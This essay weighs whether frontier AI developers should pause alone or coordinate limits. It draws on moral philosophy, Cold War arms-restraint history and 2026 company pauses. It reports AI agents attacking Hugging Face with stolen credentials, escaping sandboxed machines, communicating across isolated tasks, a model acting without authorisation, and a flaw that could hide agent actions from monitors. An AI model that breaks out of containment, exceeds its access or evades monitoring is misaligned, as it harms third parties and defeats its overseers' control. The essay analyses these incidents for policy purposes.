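Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest case for staying at the frontier, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, a leading company develops and publishes safety methods that others can adopt. Its good practices attract talented people, which puts pressure on other companies to match those practices. Its reports on the risks of its models help the public and governments supervise the industry. Amodei says the strategy does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

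Anthropic's pressure on its rivals works partly through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But thezvi suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, so its rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much it matters to recruits.

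Rivals do sometimes copy Anthropic. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that when Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But thezvi found two months later that the companies were not giving evaluators all the access they had promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so we can't infer from this episode that rivals would copy a pause.

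The race to the top assumes that rivals follow a leader's example, which is hard to reconcile with the futility argument's assumption that they would ignore its restraint. Both can be true only if rivals copy practices that are easy to adopt or attract staff, but not those that would slow them down. That is plausible, but then influence gained at the frontier would do little to slow the race either, except through governments.

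Evidence from other fields also suggests that one party's rule can spread. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to automatic halts in stock trading, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. All of these rules survived, so we can't learn much from them about how often such attempts fail. Few of them probably cost their first adopter as much as a long pause would cost an AI company.

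Amodei acknowledges the main objection, that although a leading company has more influence, being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi puts it more strongly, arguing that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic leads others to race as well, and that this is a bad trade if the standards at Anthropic's "top" are still far too low.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much influence would be needed. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 75 percent with three. To offset the extra speed, a third developer would have to reduce the hazard at all three by about 45 percent. Even that would not be quite enough, because developers in the model race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. The comparison does overstate the danger the third developer adds, because if it closed, some of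 its staff, chips and investment would go to the other two. Still, the model suggests that a few good practices would not justify joining a race as dangerous as the one Gan assumes.

A company already in the race has a different choice, between leading and slowing down a little. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in front, and thezvi makes the same point about second place. The fear of losing influence is therefore a good argument against a pause of several years, in which a company could lose its researchers and revenue, but a weak one against a pause of two or three months, given how often the lead already changes. A company that always saves its influence for a more important occasion also gets none of the benefit that was supposed to justify the race.

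### If someone else would do it anyway

Even if rivals would do the same work just as soon, a developer isn't necessarily justified in doing it. Philosophers examined this defence in the 1970s, often using weapons research as an example.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older chemist offers him work in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. Under utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

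Williams doubts that this is the right answer. He objects that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to stop others from doing as for what they do themselves. George would have to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in the calculation, and give them up whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would produce the best outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. But he accepts that integrity can be outweighed. In a companion case, where Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth himself, Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot.

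George has a better excuse than most people who build frontier AI, because the dangerous work goes more slowly if he takes the job. A careful company that needs to stay near the front to keep its influence has to work fast, so it can use George's excuse only if its influence does more good than its speed does harm. The appeal to integrity applies more naturally to a person deciding whether to take such a job than to the company offering it.

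Jonathan Glover is more sympathetic to judging acts by their results. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Troubled by what they have done, they later return, and each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred villagers. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager for them to notice. It would be absurd to call the second raid harmless. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even if that share is too small for anyone to perceive.

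Glover does not extend this to cases with a sharp threshold. When a candidate wins by thousands of votes, one extra vote makes no difference that matters, because the candidate would have won without it. His account therefore distinguishes an act with little effect from an act with none.

AI risks include both kinds. If each developer's work adds to the total danger, as in Gan's model, one developer's restraint reduces that danger, like leaving some of the beans on the plates. If the danger depends only on when someone first builds a dangerous system, and a rival will build it just as soon anyway, restraint makes no difference, like the superfluous vote.

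### From no effect to no duty

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong even if it changes nothing. In his example, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If only the separate effect of each act counted, neither gunman would have done anything wrong, since the victim would have died anyway. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Two companies that each release an equally dangerous system would be in a similar position, and neither could excuse itself by saying that the other's system would have caused the harm anyway.

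This argument is stronger as a criticism of those who race than as advice to a single company. If one gunman lowers his weapon, he avoids taking part in the killing but does not save the victim. When a company sacrifices a great deal by holding back and protects nobody, some people will think its employees and shareholders have a reasonable complaint. The case for restraint then depends on something like integrity in Williams's sense, or on the chance that others will follow.

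That chance can matter even when it is small. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan considers a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order of 25, so the average purchase accounts for one chicken. Similarly, a follower whose pause delays nothing directly might have a 5 percent chance of setting off a year-long pause by the whole industry. Its expected contribution would be about 18 days of delay, minus whatever delay is expected to be lost because rivals might speed up.

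Mark Budolfson (2019) objects that such averages can mislead. Long supply chains waste food and keep spare stock, so a single purchase may be far less likely to change an order than the size of the batch suggests. An AI company that hopes to set an example likewise cannot assume that its influence equals its share of the industry. It has to ask which rival, investor or government would act differently, and why.

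Even if a company has no duty to pause alone, it may still have a duty to say how dangerous its work is, to slow down if its rivals do, and to support a common rule. Amodei accepts the last of these. In a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes, he calls regulation the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. A company that says it cannot slow down alone needs another reason to oppose such a rule, because the rule would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

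## What happened when states and AI companies held back alone?

According to the futility argument, rivals will ignore one side's restraint or take advantage of it. Several times during and just after the Cold War, one superpower held back first. Once, the other side reciprocated within eight days. Another time, the other side signed a treaty and secretly built up the weapons it had promised to give up. In 2026, AI companies also delayed releases and stopped some training without waiting for their rivals. Their decisions are harder to judge because they are recent and outsiders see little of what the companies do.

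### Osgood's plan for winning a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan for restraint between enemies in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought the superpowers distrusted each other too much to negotiate large cuts in weapons, so one of them should begin with a small concession. He called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

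Under GRIT, a state announces each step beforehand and invites its rival to reciprocate. It takes the step on schedule whether or not the rival does, in a form the rival can check. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists on that point and keeps its later steps small. It never gives up its ability to deter an attack.

In an assurance game, such a concession works by changing the rival's beliefs. In the worked example with a 40 percent risk of disaster, a developer does better to hold back once it thinks its rival is more than about 55 percent likely to do the same. Suppose its estimate starts at 30 percent and it then sees its rival make a concession. If every rival that intends to hold back would make this concession, and half of those that intend to race would too, the estimate rises only to 46 percent. If the concession gives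 up so much that only a tenth of the racers would make it, the estimate rises to 81 percent. A small concession is safe to make but changes the estimate less, which is a good reason to follow it with larger ones. In a prisoner's dilemma even a large concession fails, because the rival does better by racing whatever it expects the other side to do.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. The Soviet press printed his speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country was ending production of strategic bombers. This was probably a small sacrifice, since missiles were replacing them. Eight weeks after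 the speech, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world test of ideas like Osgood's and thought the results supported them. But Kennedy gave up very little. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could keep testing underground, where it later carried out more tests than it had in all the years before the treaty. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so neither had to rely on trust.

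Khrushchev had his own reasons to agree. The two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier, they had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. In the West, public protest against fallout had added to the pressure for an agreement. Kennedy's speech probably brought forward an agreement that both leaders already wanted. All three nuclear powers had paused testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, so restraint may not last even when a rival reciprocates.

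### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, regardless of what other countries did. The United States limited its research to defence and had destroyed its stocks by 1973. According to Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), American officials doubted that these weapons had much military value, because their effects were slow and hard to predict. They also expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and worried that American research would help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

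The Soviet Union publicly followed. It had insisted on negotiating about chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that condition in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Yet it secretly and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Kremlin did not admit the truth until 1992.

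The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections, and work on vaccines can look much like work on weapons. The lack of verification also undermined the example the United States had set by giving up its biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet program Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, has said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly continuing their program too.

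Nixon's decision still seems to have been good for the United States, whether or not it changed Soviet behaviour. The country gave up weapons it did not expect to need, and the convention gave it a rule it could hold other states to. The decision is a poor precedent for a company asked to withhold its best product, because the company would lose revenue it wants.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

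Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The moratorium followed Osgood's advice quite closely. Gorbachev announced it in advance, kept to it for almost 19 months although the United States did not reciprocate, and chose a step that seismographs could largely monitor. The Soviet military also lost a year and a half of weapons development. But the Reagan administration wanted to develop new weapons and said it needed tests to keep existing ones reliable. It also argued that the Soviet Union had hurried through its own tests before stopping, and that nobody could adequately verify a ban. If the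 wish for new weapons was the real reason, the administration preferred to test even if the Soviet Union did not, and no Soviet gesture could have changed its choice.

The moratorium did have some effect in the United States. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to halt most American tests for a year, though it dropped the measure before that October's summit in Reykjavik. The Soviet government also let American scientists place seismometers near its main test site, which weakened the claim that it would never accept monitoring on its territory. A second Soviet moratorium, in October 1991, was much more successful. France stopped testing in April 1992, and Congress imposed a halt on American tests that autumn. By then the Cold War was over and the United States needed new warheads much less.

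### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two announcements covered thousands of warheads, while the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

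The United States again gave up little, since many of the weapons were meant for a war in Germany against the Warsaw Pact, which had dissolved that summer. It acted quickly mainly because the failed coup in Moscow in August had made American officials worry about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Gorbachev shared that worry. By May 1992, all the Soviet short-range warheads outside Russia had been moved there, probably much sooner than would have been possible through a treaty.

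Bush's initiative got both sides to act quickly, but neither could inspect what the other destroyed, so Washington could not confirm Russia's cuts. American officials have since said that Russia did not keep all its promises, and Russia still has far more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

The AI companies' restraint in 2026 began with Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Anthropic first had them in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October post in which Amodei gave this account and wrote that the company had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

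Customers could see that Mythos was not on sale, so this restraint was easier to check than a pause in training. But only Anthropic knew when the model was ready and how much money it was giving up. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a highly critical essay from Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

By October, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, the company was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched it at exploiting software flaws. Restricting Mythos could therefore give defenders a few months to repair their systems, but it could not keep the capability scarce for long. Nothing suggests that the Chinese developer worked faster because Anthropic waited. Holding back a release may even slow rivals a little, since they cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use.

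### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the site's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be working in isolation from one another.

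On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. OpenAI also said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause did not keep its flagship off the market for long.

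Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Anthropic had just reviewed 141,000 test runs and found break-ins by its own models, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. These incidents gave the companies a common reason to be careful, so we can't conclude from a slowdown that one followed another.

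In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's supply of computing power at the time, and that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Training models and serving customers require the same chips, so OpenAI would have given up less by pausing training then than at most other times.

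A second incident led to a stricter pause. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used part of its pause in training to have its strongest models attack its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that OpenAI had moved training into an offline environment. Its agents had found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training, so the pause may have made later training safer even though it caused little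 delay.

Outsiders could check only part of this. The dates of the pause come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

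OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. It had planned to release the model in October, but its researchers were worried that the model acted without authorisation. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, so the decision seems to have left the company without a new flagship for several weeks at most.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the delay was meant to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay.

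The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security. It has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News. If Amodei is not satisfied with the progress by January, he will extend the delay.

Anthropic also decided that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the resulting delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

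Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining may slow AI progress less than its 14-day wait. Using a model of AI development, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

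Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model, but it stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland's estimate also comes from the AI Futures Project's model, so the two do not independently support each other. Neither estimate shows what rivals would do.

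### What rivals did in the autumn

Although the heads of OpenAI and Google had backed Amodei's September call for slower progress, all three leading companies went on releasing models:

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | New models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
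| 1 October | OpenAI's pause ends | |
| October to 18 November | | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus mentions the delay in pretraining | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By 17 November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the delay and the 14-day wait | |

Google's releases are the clearest sign that support for pacing did not lead to fewer launches. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, contrasts them with Anthropic's delay and quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". But Google must have done much of the work on these models before OpenAI's pause, and it released the last of them 12 days before Amodei's announcement, so the releases can't show that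 Google sped up because a rival held back. They fit better with Google keeping to its own schedule. In the earlier example of a three-month lead, a pause keeps its full direct effect when the rival does this.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic within hours with a statement but no delay of its own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Their proposal set no numerical limit or date, so rivals could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping to it.

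A few days earlier, OpenAI had done something closer to what Osgood advised. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it published figures on how much its models had improved at predicting text during pretraining and asked other developers to do the same, so that everyone could measure the pace of progress. By early December, it was too soon to know whether they would.

### Can outsiders trust a voluntary pause?

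Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic alone also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. These objections are correct, and they are more serious for the 14-day rule because outsiders would see almost no trace if Anthropic broke it. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

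However, the evidence for the delay goes beyond a company blog post. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. For this reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something. Many employees would also know if the story were untrue.

Outside evaluators can study a developer's pace from within. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, until the end of October, and found that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so the public still has to take much on trust.

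The critics' second complaint is about motive. Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls the appeal to pace the frontier a "moat", a barrier that protects established companies from new competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, which Tech Trenches takes as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a cost. The rise is poor evidence either way, because investors had been able to read about the delay for a month and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

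A pause that suits the company can still make its next model safer. OpenAI's repairs are just as useful if it was also short of chips, and better protection against the theft of Anthropic's models would be valuable even if it also reassured investors. Motive matters more for predicting what the companies will do next. A rival learns little from a pause that a company determined to race would also have made. Holding back Mythos and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra are stronger signals than delaying a model by six weeks when no customer was expecting it yet.

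Most of these measures were also not designed to get rivals to respond in kind. OpenAI stopped training because it had lost control of its agents, and Anthropic told the public about its delay only after the delay had begun. Neither company named a step that a rival could take in return for a longer pause. The fact that no rival matched their pauses is therefore weak evidence about whether an open invitation would work. Lifland wants the United States to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious about an agreement. Under this proposal, if China refused and was determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

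## How can competing companies slow down together?

The pauses of 2026 did not depend on how rivals responded, yet the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both say the industry needs common limits. In separate plans published on 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to set the limits, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on them among themselves.

### What the companies proposed

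Amodei asked for more with each essay. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for something like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment, but the proposal didn't limit how fast a company could train the next one.

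In September, in the first "We Must Pace the Frontier" essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

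NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing it further. He thought companies could evade limits on the computers used for training more easily than tests of how a model behaves.

The November essay turned this into an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

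- developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally;
- the government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both training and release;
- evaluators work inside each company;
- developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successor;
- models cannot pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

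In their reply, Altman and Brockman said their proposed limits on superintelligence could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue for limits partly because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Their other reason is that OpenAI often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

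The two plans overlap a good deal, and neither would stop development. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan gives governments no specific role and leaves open who would verify the limits and what would happen to a company that ignored them. Those gaps matter because the available arrangements differ mainly in who checks compliance and what the penalty for cheating is. The table lists these arrangements from weakest to strongest.

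| Arrangement | What triggers restraint | Who checks | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel pledges | Each company's own decision | Journalists and researchers, from outside | Any lead it builds, minus some reputation |
| Conditional commitments | Named rivals also sign | The signatories | A lead until the others notice |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company has promised | Outsiders with inside access | A shorter lead, minus bad publicity |
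| Industry standards body | Rules agreed by the members | The body's inspectors | A lead, minus the benefits of membership |
| Shared capability thresholds | A model reaches an agreed score | Whoever runs the test | A lead, if it can keep its score down |
| Legal limits | Conditions written into law | A regulator or licensed assessors | A lead, minus legal penalties |

### Promises made side by side

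Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how tempting it is to break a pledge. Suppose three equal developers promise to put no more than 10 percent of their computing power into capability research, and one secretly keeps using 50 percent. By Gan's formulas, the cheat finishes the takeoff period about ten months before the others, and its chance of winning the commercial prize rises from 33 to 52 percent. The probability of catastrophe also rises, from 52 to about 61 percent. After allowing for that, the cheat's expected payoff is only about 5 percent higher than if it had kept its word.

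Stricter pledges are more tempting to break, so the pledges that would do the most good most need enforcement. Under Gan's best common rule, a limit of 0.06 percent, a company that cheats gains at least 40 percent.

Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. Because the scores cover only what outsiders could confirm, some of those companies may have had good security that they didn't disclose.

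At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised that by the following February they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR counted twelve such frameworks in March 2025. Anthropic, one of the signatories, dropped its separate pledge to pause less than two years after the summit.

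OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team assigned to this work had never received anything close to that. These cases are too few to be conclusive, but companies seem more likely to keep promises to publish documents than promises to give up computing power.

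### A moratorium that held

Biologists succeeded in pausing some of their research in 1974. That July, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee worried mainly about bacteria that might acquire new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. As far as is known, everyone complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

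The recombinant DNA scientists were rivals too, but they competed for discoveries and prizes. Their moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. Journals and public funders could punish anyone who ignored it. Most importantly, nobody had a product to sell yet. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in April 1976, more than a year after the moratorium ended.

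Compliance slipped once there was more to gain. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing two other groups to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before NIH had certified it. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again with an approved plasmid, but the breach became a public scandal that autumn. NIH's rules did not bind private companies. Frontier developers are in a much harder position than Berg's colleagues were, because they already have revenue in the tens of billions of dollars and have promised to spend far more.

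### Slowing down only if rivals do

A conditional commitment takes effect only if named rivals also hold back, so a company that signs doesn't risk slowing down alone. In the worked example without any risk of disaster, two developers that both sign and comply get 4 each. If one signs and the other refuses, both race and get 2 each, the same as without the offer. Signing is therefore safe, but it doesn't ensure compliance, because either developer can still get 5 by racing in secret. If racing carries a 40 percent risk of disaster, the secret racer gets only 3, so each developer has good reason to comply as long as it is confident that the other will.

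If every company promises to slow down only after the others have, none will start. A third party could instead collect signatures from the companies and, once it had enough, announce a date for all of them to slow down. A group of American states uses this method in a compact to elect the president by national popular vote, which takes effect only when its members hold a majority of electoral votes.

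It is harder to decide how many companies must sign before the agreement takes effect. If all five leading American developers must sign, any one of them can block it, but if only four must, the fifth can stay out and take customers from the others while they slow down.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI alone would judge the odds and the rival's values, so no rival can count on the promise.

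Neither of the November plans names a set of companies whose agreement would start a slowdown. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that he will discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Evaluators inside each company

An agreement to slow down needs a way to catch companies that cheat, and the reports companies publish about themselves are a poor one. Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes giving outsiders access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and letting them publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions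 for confidentiality and security. He also expects this arrangement to help companies agree on voluntary standards while they wait for a law, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with safety advancing at half of full speed, a company that races unnoticed for six months builds a three-month lead. If an evaluator notices after one month, the lead is only about two weeks. This can reassure rivals only if every company admits evaluators and lets them examine research in progress as well as finished models.

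Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders who see a problem at most AI companies can ask, warn or publish, but have no power to stop it. Their access is incomplete too, as METR's heavily redacted findings at Anthropic showed. Banking supervision, which Amodei uses as a model for embedded evaluators, also began by agreement among the banks, and legislators made it binding only later.

Legal power doesn't guarantee results either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Fed's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

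### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the best test so far of inspecting AI companies without limiting how fast they develop AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. These include an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties. No Chinese developer signed it.

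Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race because each developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before. An audit does not affect the racing hurdle, because it changes neither the number of competitors nor the prize for arriving early.

Better safety work would still help. Gan considers a rule requiring every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, which is probably far more than the Accord's auditors will achieve. Under this rule, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent if the developers keep racing, and to about 4 percent if they also follow a common limit on capability research.

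The argument is convincing for the Accord as signed, but it does not apply to every kind of audit. Gan assumes that safety depends on how much computing power a company devotes to it, but some precautions mainly take time, such as a long trial of a model under close watch. An auditor who could delay training until that work was finished would in effect limit how fast the company could develop AI. Amodei's legislation would give testers that power, whereas the Accord's auditors have no penalty to back up a refusal.

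The autumn's releases fit Gan's prediction but are weak evidence for it, because the companies had probably begun work on those models before they signed.

### A standards body, and the problem of competition law

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. It would give companies one set of rules instead of several private ones, and it could expel members that broke the shared rules. Whether expulsion would hurt a company depends on how much customers, insurers and governments value membership.

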